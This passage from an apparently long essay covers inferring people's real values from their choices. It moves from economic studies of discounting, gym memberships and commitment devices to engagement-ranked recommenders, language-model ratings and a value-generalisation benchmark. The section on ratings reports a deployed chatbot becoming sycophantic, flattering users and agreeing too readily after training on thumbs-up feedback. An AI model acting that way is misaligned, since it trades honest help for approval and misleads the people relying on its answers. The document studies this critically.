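So far the observer has known how the person discounts. Economists have used dynamic discrete choice models to study cases where the discounting is also unknown. In these models, as in IRL, a person repeatedly picks from a few options based on their immediate utility and discounted future value. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices don't identify the discount factor in these models without further restrictions.

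For example, suppose someone goes to the gym exactly half the time, and each visit adds 10 to the value of their future. Going and staying home must then be equally attractive on average, so the unpleasantness of a visit must equal 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 fits if the unpleasantness is 9, one of 0.5 fits if it is 5, and one of 0 fits if it is 0. The full result is stronger, because the observer doesn't know the future value either. Whatever discount factor we choose, some set of utilities explains all the choices perfectly. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers therefore often fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95.

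To do better, a researcher can look for something that changes a person's future without changing the present. The assumption that a variable has no effect on current utility is called an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord cite an earlier study of textbooks, which assumed that a book's expected resale price doesn't affect how useful it is this term. Suppose students expect to resell one of two equally useful books for $40 more next year. If they will pay at most $36 more for it now, their yearly discount factor is 0.9, and if they will pay at most $20 more, it is 0.5. Similarly, the expected quality of future games affects the value of buying a console without affecting the games someone can play today.

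Another approach starts with the last period of a phone contract, when the customer has no future under that contract to consider. The choice of plan in that period therefore reveals only current utility. Once the researcher knows that utility, choices in the period before reveal how much weight the customer gave to the last period.

Abbring and Daljord found that an exclusion restriction is less powerful than many researchers had assumed, because it generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, and not always to one. Suppose an offer gives someone 10 next month but takes 10 away the month after. It is worth 10γ − 10γ² now, where γ is the monthly discount factor. If the person values it at 1.6, γ could be 0.2 or 0.8, because an impatient person gives little weight to the gain and a patient person sees it nearly cancelled by the loss. A second restriction can help, because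 the true value has to satisfy both. Some problems have only one solution, including ones where a person decides when to stop something for good.

Describing a person who is especially impatient about the present takes at least two discount parameters, one for the drop from now to later and one for each further period. For example, if someone's choices show that they give a weight of 0.63 to next week and 0.567 to the week after, the weekly factor is 0.567/0.63 = 0.9, and the extra drop from now to later is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying both parameters requires at least two exclusion restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) replaces exclusion restrictions with assumptions about the shape of people's payoffs, which might come from economic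 theory.

The viewer's log may contain a natural exclusion restriction, because a day off tomorrow makes tiredness less harmful but doesn't make tonight's video any better. If the viewer goes to bed much earlier before working days, they are giving tomorrow some weight. To estimate how much, the assistant would have to know how much worse tiredness is on a working day than on a day off. The restriction would fail if looking forward to a day off made the evening more enjoyable.

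Choices can sometimes refute exclusion restrictions, whereas a model without them can fit any choices. But these restrictions rely on other assumptions that are hard to check. Abbring and Daljord's model assumes that people have correct expectations and discount exponentially, and that the researcher knows the statistical distribution of the random influences on choice. If the researcher assumes almost nothing about that distribution, every discount factor from 0 to 1 remains possible.

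### People who paid for visits they didn't make

The assumption of correct expectations is doubtful for real gym members. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years, using billing records and a log of every visit. New members could pay monthly with automatic renewal, pay for a year in advance, or pay per visit. At two of the clubs, each visit cost $10 with a ten-visit pass.

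Gym members who paid a monthly fee of over $70 went on average 4.3 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them more than $17. Eighty percent of monthly members would have paid less with passes. In a separate survey, members predicted 9.5 visits a month, while the actual average was 4.17. Monthly members also kept paying for an average of 2.3 full months between their last visit and the end of their membership.

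This looks like the naive person in Skalse and Abate's example. A sophisticated person might also pay a flat fee, deliberately, because free visits make it easier to go, but would see that putting off cancellation is expensive. DellaVigna and Malmendier's calculations suggest that sophisticated members with moderate present bias would delay for less than two weeks. Naive members, who always expect to cancel tomorrow, would delay for about as long as the real members did.

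Even so, the study doesn't show that members were giving in to temptation. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that people who overestimate their future ability to get desirable things done would behave in the same way. They expect more free evenings than they get, and less trouble cancelling. Pressure from sales staff could also explain some of the findings, though not the survey predictions. Three years of detailed records were therefore enough to reject the idea that members chose well with accurate expectations, but not to distinguish weak self-control from bad forecasts about everyday life.

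More experience might not separate these explanations either. A member who learns that exercise is harder than she thought will stop buying memberships, and so will a naive member who learns that she never goes. The difference is that the second member, now sophisticated, still wishes she went.

### People who restrict their own choices

Someone who wants to exercise but expects not to has a reason to accept a penalty for staying away. If the gym in Skalse and Abate's example adds a fine of 2 for going home after buying a membership, exercising is still worth −1 at the door, but going home is now worth −2, so the sophisticated hyperbolic discounter exercises. At the start, the membership is worth 1 to her, and she buys it. The woman who has learned that the effort really costs 28 wouldn't buy it, because the plan is worth −1.9 to her with or without the fine. This kind of arrangement is called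 a commitment device, and wanting one is much better evidence of a conflict between plans and temptation than breaking a plan is.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested demand for a new commitment savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen themselves. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group.

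The survey had also asked people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and between similar sums in six and seven months. As the theory predicts, women who were impatient only about the nearer choice were more likely to open the account, by about 16 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and the effect for men was small and not statistically significant.

There are other reasons for caution. Another group of clients received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and their average savings did not differ by a statistically significant amount from those of clients offered the new account. Half of the new accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit. Some clients may have wanted to keep money from relatives rather than from their future selves, in which case opening the account reflected a conflict within the family. Clients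 renewed the restriction on 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their target date. That could be strong evidence that they endorsed the restriction, but clients with very little in an account may not have thought about it at all.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, raise a more basic doubt. In an experiment on gym attendance, they offered 1,248 people contracts that restricted their options or penalised them, with no financial upside. Many people accepted contracts to go more often, and these increased attendance. But about half of those people also accepted contracts to go less often, and a consistent temptation to skip the gym can't explain both choices. Accepting a contract also had little relation to measures of people's time inconsistency, and making people more aware of it reduced demand for the contracts. Many participants were probably unsure what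 the contracts were worth to them, or wrong about their own self-control.

This means that accepting the offer to turn the television off at midnight is weaker evidence of a lapse than it first seemed. The probability of a lapse rose to 0.92 only because we assumed that very few contented viewers would accept. If 30% of them would, it rises only to 0.8. As a check based on Carrera and colleagues' design, the assistant could also offer to keep the television on until 2 a.m., whatever the viewer wants at midnight. Accepting both offers would probably show little more than a willingness to accept offers.

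Commitment devices are also a risky way to help people. *When Commitment Fails* examines whether people choose the right contract, using another Philippine savings account with fixed instalments and a default penalty that clients set themselves. The account raised savings substantially on average, but a person who overestimates their self-control may accept a penalty too small to change what they do, and then pay it. Someone fully naive about their self-control problems sees no need for a commitment device, so refusing one isn't evidence that a person is content.

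### Which self speaks for the person

Even if the observer knows that Ana's forecasts are accurate, that she discounts hyperbolically, and that her desire to exercise lasts only until she gets to the door, it still doesn't know whether going home is a lapse. That depends on whether her preference when she plans or her preference when she acts should count as what she wants on the whole.

Economists often side with the planner, because she isn't facing an immediate temptation and because, in this example, Ana favours exercising whenever we ask her in advance. Exercising also wins if we add up the rewards without discounting, since −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. But giving every moment equal weight is a value judgement that we can't infer from Ana's choices. The Ana at the door could reply that the planner finds it easy to favour exercise because someone else has to do it.

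A person's plans do not always reflect their more abstract or important concerns. Suppose a father plans every week to work on Sunday, and every Sunday plays with his children instead. Formally, he is like Ana, because he gives up a delayed benefit when something more attractive is close. Yet many people, perhaps including him, would say that his plans come from anxiety about work and that playing with his children reflects what he cares about. A model that treated all present bias as error would help him stick to his plan to work, even if he cares more about the time with his children.

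In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way to judge people's welfare without choosing between selves. They count one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Ana chooses in advance to exercise but chooses to stay home when the time comes, so neither is clearly better. But she would never choose to pay for a membership and not use it if she were offered that outcome as a package, so it is clearly worse than not joining. An assistant using this standard could warn her about wasting the fee but couldn't tell her whether to exercise.

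Bernheim and Rangel also allow an observer to discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. The woman who thought the effort would cost 16 misunderstood what she was buying, so the observer can discard her purchase and rely on her choice to go home. Ana understands everything at the door, so there is no such reason to discard either of her choices. The approach is most helpful when a person has forecast badly, and it often gives no answer when their ranking of the options has changed.

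Robert Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux are more sceptical of attempts to remove mistakes from people's preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts their choices, and tries to recover what the inner agent wants. They object that psychology doesn't explain how this agent would arrive at consistent preferences. They imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect information, attention and self-control, who might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter. This customer hasn't made an error of reasoning that an economist could correct.

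This is a strong objection to assuming that everyone has one true underlying ranking. It is weaker when people judge their own choices to be mistakes as they make them. A viewer who presses play while thinking "I should be in bed" disagrees with their own action, and we can call it a lapse without assuming an inner rational agent. The case is different when a viewer thinks at midnight that the video is worth it and at breakfast that it wasn't, because their judgement has changed along with their choice.

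Data could help to distinguish these two viewers. An assistant could tell the viewer how tired they were after similar nights, then ask for their judgement at midnight and again at breakfast. If the viewer favoured sleep both times but still played the video, the late nights would be lapses by any standard the viewer holds. Experiments could also show how steeply the person discounted later rewards, whether a reversal was systematic, and whether a better forecast would have prevented it.

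If the two judgements still conflict when the viewer has the same information both times, more choices will not show which one should count. Someone has to decide how much authority to give each. The viewer is probably the best person to ask, but their answer may depend on the time of day they are asked.

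## What happens when systems learn from short-run choices

The video service has to pick the viewer's next video without knowing whether to go by the viewer's judgement at midnight or at breakfast. Most such services go by engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, likes and watch time. They train a recommender system to predict which items a user will engage with, and show those first. Millions of people therefore already use systems that learn what they want from what they do in the moment. If lapses are as hard to recognise as the gym examples suggest, these systems will probably sometimes serve people badly, and researchers can check whether they do.

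### More videos, less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. It assumes that the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, so greed can't explain the results. The platform is like a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped someone would take it away.

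In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app. It gets some value from each video until it has had enough. The impulsive side only reacts to the video on the screen. If that video grips it, the next one starts before the reflective side has a say. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective side.
- W is what the same time would be worth to the person elsewhere.
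- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video grips the impulsive side, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average because of the impulsive side, and loses W on each. So

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

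session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the person doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that a video is worth 3, the time is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.8, so the viewer wants five videos on average. Here is what happens as the videos become more moreish and nothing else changes:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
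| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0, because the viewer stays away |

A team that kept every change that lengthened sessions would move down this table, and each step would look like an improvement until the viewer suddenly quit. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that if only moreishness varies, sessions are longest when the viewer's benefit has fallen to zero.

Longer sessions can also mean that the viewer benefits more. If the videos had no impulsive pull but the viewer wanted nine of them instead of five, the benefit would be 18. The platform would see the same nine-video sessions as in the third row of the table, where the benefit is 6. Moreishness isn't always harmful, since gripping videos may also be more enjoyable. If the value of a video were 3 + p, the benefit would rise from 10 to about 11.5 at a moreishness of 0.55, then fall as sessions kept getting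 longer. Sessions can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to impulse, as when a series of instructional videos takes an hour to explain what one short video could have covered.

Some remedies follow from the model. A platform could ask people how long they meant to stay. If they say five videos and watch nine, the four extra videos imply a moreishness of 0.8. The platform could also insert reminders to take a break. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value or pull and doesn't change how much the person wants videos. In the fourth row of the table, this would cut the average session from 14 items to about 10 and raise the benefit from 1 to about 5.

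These results are about a hypothetical user, and they depend on an undefended assumption in the model. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of videos, but it would also mean that a father who abandons his Sunday work to play with his children is giving in to impulse.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

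Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

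Overall, users slightly preferred the posts the ranking picked to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political posts it picked less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18. The ranking also favoured angry posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and posts hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading the posts it picked, though also a little happier.

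Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based feed. Time spent was therefore a tolerable guide to what users said they wanted overall, but a poor one for political content. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that engagement ranking simply exploits people, and it fits the model, in which engagement and benefit can rise together for one kind of content but not for another.

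Milli and her co-authors also built a third feed for each user from the ten posts that the user rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than Twitter's feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. So ranking posts by stated preferences instead of engagement would not always change feeds in the way that critics of social media hope. The third feed had only about 20 posts to choose from, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

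The audit doesn't measure long-term values. A user who says "yes, more like this" a few seconds after reading a post is more reflective than one who lingers on it, but may feel differently about a year of such posts. Following an account is arguably closer to a plan, since people decide to do it in advance. But the system still influences that decision, because users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

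### Coming back as a sign of benefit

Platforms rarely have survey answers for most of their users, but they always know who comes back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose to use this. Their idea is that a gripping but worthless video may draw someone back within hours, while something of real benefit to them makes them more likely to return for weeks. In simplified form, the rate at which a person visits is

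visit rate = base rate + sum over past items of [pull × fast decay + benefit × slow decay]

Suppose the pull of a video halves every six hours and the effect of its benefit halves every 30 days. After three days, the pull has fallen to about 1/4,000 of its original strength, while the effect of the benefit is still at 93%, so visits later in the week are evidence about benefit alone. With enough visits following different mixtures of items, an observer can estimate the pull and the benefit of each kind of item and recommend the kinds with the larger benefit. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible within their model and test it on simulated data.

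The method assumes that only benefit has a lasting effect, but habits last too. If the viewer habitually opens the app at eleven each night, the habit may take months to fade, and the formula would record it as benefit. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid smartphone users to cut down on social media for a limited period, and found that they still used it less after the payments ended. The economists interpret this as a sign that the use was habit-forming, and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Some participants may instead have discovered during the paid period that they preferred life with less social media. In either case, much of their earlier return to the apps was not a sign of lasting benefit.

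An observer could look for interruptions that break the habit without changing the service, such as a lost phone or a month abroad. Returning to the videos after a month without them is better evidence that a viewer values them than never missing a night. It still isn't conclusive, since the viewer may return because their friends are there or because they have nothing else to do at that hour.

Return visits are limited evidence of benefit even when habit plays no part. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, the reflective side alone decides whether to open the app, so every visit is a considered choice. Yet the viewer comes back in the first four rows of the table, whether the benefit is 10 or 1, so a return shows only that the viewer expects the visit to be better than nothing. People may also stop visiting a service because it helped them. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) assumes that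 more relevant content brings people back more often, though their interest declines as they keep watching. That assumption suits entertainment, but a jobseeker who finds the right job through a website has good reason to stop using it.

### Ratings and flattery

Language models learn from a different short-run signal, people's opinions of answers they have just read. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour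 more agreeable answers.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It does show that asking people what they prefer isn't enough by itself to learn their long-term values. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, given with no obvious temptation to resist. But people give it before they have acted on the advice, so it can reflect the pleasure of being told they are right but not how the advice turned out.

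### When people want to think for themselves

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) study people who ask language models subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They call an answer "oracular" if it directly supplies the interpretation, decision or wording instead of helping the user work it out. They trained four small open models to give fewer such answers, then asked people to choose between each model's original answers and its new ones.

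The 198 participants each judged ten pairs of answers. Those who picked the answer they preferred chose the less directive one 46% of the time. Those who had to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time. The difference from an even split is statistically significant in both groups (p = 0.006 and p = 0.048). But the test appears to treat the roughly 1,980 choices as independent, although each person made ten of them, so the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest.

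Critics of immediate ratings would expect a result in this direction, but the second group was following an instruction. The experiment did not measure whether these people wanted to think for themselves, or which answer had served them better a month later. It shows that people can judge an answer by a longer-term goal when given one. A developer would still have to learn which users have that goal, and for which questions.

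The language models did badly at working out users' goals themselves. Cheng and colleagues had models guess a user's three most plausible long-term goals before answering, but this did not significantly reduce directive answers. They also let models decide whether the user wanted a quick answer, a chance to learn, or to figure things out alone. Three commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assumed the user wanted a quick answer 49% to 58% of the time, while small open models assumed this at most 8% of the time. We can't tell which were right, because the data didn't include the users' actual goals, but such different guesses about the same requests can't all be good.

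Systems that learn from short-run signals may also shape the behaviour that later records contain. In a three-week experiment with 1,015 people, users of a chatbot that affirmed them asked directly for a judgement, decision or text in 5.4% of their messages, compared with 4.4% for users of a balanced chatbot. The share also rose over the three weeks in the affirming group. A chatbot that pushed back had much the same overall effect (5.5%), so the cause may be the model's firm stance rather than flattery. The differences are small, but developers who trained on those conversations would be learning from requests that their own model had helped to create, which is a mild version of the influence that Carroll and colleagues worry about.

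Longer records did help in another part of the study, by showing people what they had been doing. Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, about 141,000 messages, some going back to 2022. Only 12 had correctly named the way they used AI most often. Participants tended to think they asked for help with their own reasoning, when they mostly asked to be given an answer. After seeing a summary of their records, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less than they would like. When asked to name a change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on the models for such answers.

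This combination is promising because people can use the record to correct their beliefs about their own behaviour, and their reactions add the judgement that the record lacks. But the summary sorted their messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to see that they mostly did the first. The participants had also volunteered to share their histories, and nobody checked whether they changed their habits afterwards.

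### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that collects people's immediate and later judgements of their chatbot conversations in daily life. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or job applications, the extension prompts the person to rate it immediately. It then checks for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about where to stay. When one arrives, it shows the person the original exchange and prompts them to rate it again. It also requests permission to share the browsing history between the two events, which otherwise stays on the person's computer.

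Eight people used it for two weeks. They gave both ratings to 71 of the 182 conversations it captured, on average 44 hours apart. Trust was the only one of five qualities whose ratings changed by a statistically significant amount. People revised their trust ratings 40 times, 32 of them downwards, and the average fell by 0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed more often, but in both directions. A result this close to the usual threshold, from five tests on eight people, could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call their findings exploratory.

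The interviews help explain the later ratings. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, but found parts of it confusing and ended up with less food than expected. In both cases, the person's standards stayed the same, but they learned that the answer hadn't met them. So delayed ratings could correct many factual errors without revealing anything new about what the person values.

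Two days is also a short time to find out whether career advice was any good. The design has no comparison group, and people may become more critical whenever someone asks them to reconsider, even if nothing has happened in between. Asking for some second ratings at random times, with no related email, would show how much of the drop comes from experience.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants to make informed decisions, or that they like family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of which conclusion language models draw. The test is a small, controlled case of de Font-Reaulx's value generalization problem.

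Each trial describes a user's past choices between two AI tools, in which a "deep value" always goes together with a surface feature. For example, the user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict a new choice in which the pairing is reversed, so the tool that avoids harm now writes informally. If the model predicts that the user will pick this tool, it has followed the value. Random guessing would give that answer half the time.

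Nine models followed the value in only 30% of trials on average, and all scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate varied by value, from about half the time for tradition to much less for keeping promises and self-improvement.

Giving models more past choices made almost no difference. They scored 31% with the fewest and 30% with 40. We should expect this, because both explanations predict every past choice equally well.

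A few choices in which the value and the style favour different tools would quickly show which one the user cares about. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that the user cares about the value and 0.7 that they care about the style, and expects people to choose according to what they care about 90% of the time. If the user picks the harm-avoiding tool once despite its "wrong" style, the probability that they care about the value rises to 0.79. A second such choice raises it to 0.97. To learn an abstract concern, an assistant should therefore look for choices in which that concern conflicts with the features that usually accompany it, or ask the user about such choices. This works well for writing styles and doctors, but less well for careers, where such choices are rare.

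It is unclear how poor a score of 30% is. To check that people can tell the options apart, the researchers told them which value the user preferred, and they predicted the matching option 91% of the time. But those people already knew the value, so the check doesn't show how well a person would do at the models' task. A perfect score isn't obviously right either. Someone who cares about both harm and style may give up a little of one for a lot of the other, and their past choices don't show how much weight they give each. The researchers accept that the option matching the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The models' failure to improve much under explicit instruction is stronger evidence, since it suggests that they had trouble working out which value the examples had in common.

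The newest models in the test, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are several generations old, so the 30% figure may not apply to current systems. The argument about uninformative examples doesn't depend on which model is tested.

The benchmark also has no real users, only labels attached to choices that the researchers constructed, with options written by a language model. These simulated users have no habits or temptations, never regret anything, and always choose consistently. Nobody can ask them afterwards whether they cared about avoiding harm, because the designers decided that for them. The values are also deep only in the sense of being abstract. None of the choices involves a trade-off between the short term and the long term, so a model could score 100% and still misclassify every one of the viewer's late nights as a considered preference.

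### A study that would settle more of this

Each of these studies has a strength that the others lack. The chat histories are long but come with a single round of reactions. BITE collects later judgements, but only after two days. The benchmark tests predictions on new choices, but its choosers aren't real people. A study that combined long histories, later judgements and tests on new choices could compare methods of value learning on real people.

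Researchers would start with a year of records from volunteers, perhaps covering their evenings, spending and use of an AI assistant. They would give the same records to three systems. One would use engagement, another return visits, and the third a model of planning that allows for lapses. A fourth system would have only interviews, like the reflective conversations that Blair and colleagues tested. Each system would then make sealed predictions about choices the volunteers had not yet faced.

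Most of those choices should separate concerns that went together in the records, as an online recording of the class would for the evening student. If each volunteer faced one such choice, each method would need about 350 people to have a good chance of telling 70% accuracy from 60%. To learn about longer-term concerns, the researchers could recruit people who are finishing a degree or expecting a child, since they will soon face large decisions.

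The volunteers would also judge their own choices six months and several years later, at different times of day, sometimes with their records in front of them and sometimes without. The systems would have to predict these judgements too. In the meantime, no system should control what the volunteers see, because it could then score well by changing people to fit its predictions.

A system that predicted the choices but not the later judgements would have learned people's habits, including their lapses, while one that predicted only the judgements might have learned how people like to describe themselves. Doing well on both, especially on trade-offs the volunteers had never made before, would be strong evidence that a system had learned something about what they value. The decisions about careers and children would take longest to score, because people may need ten years to judge them.
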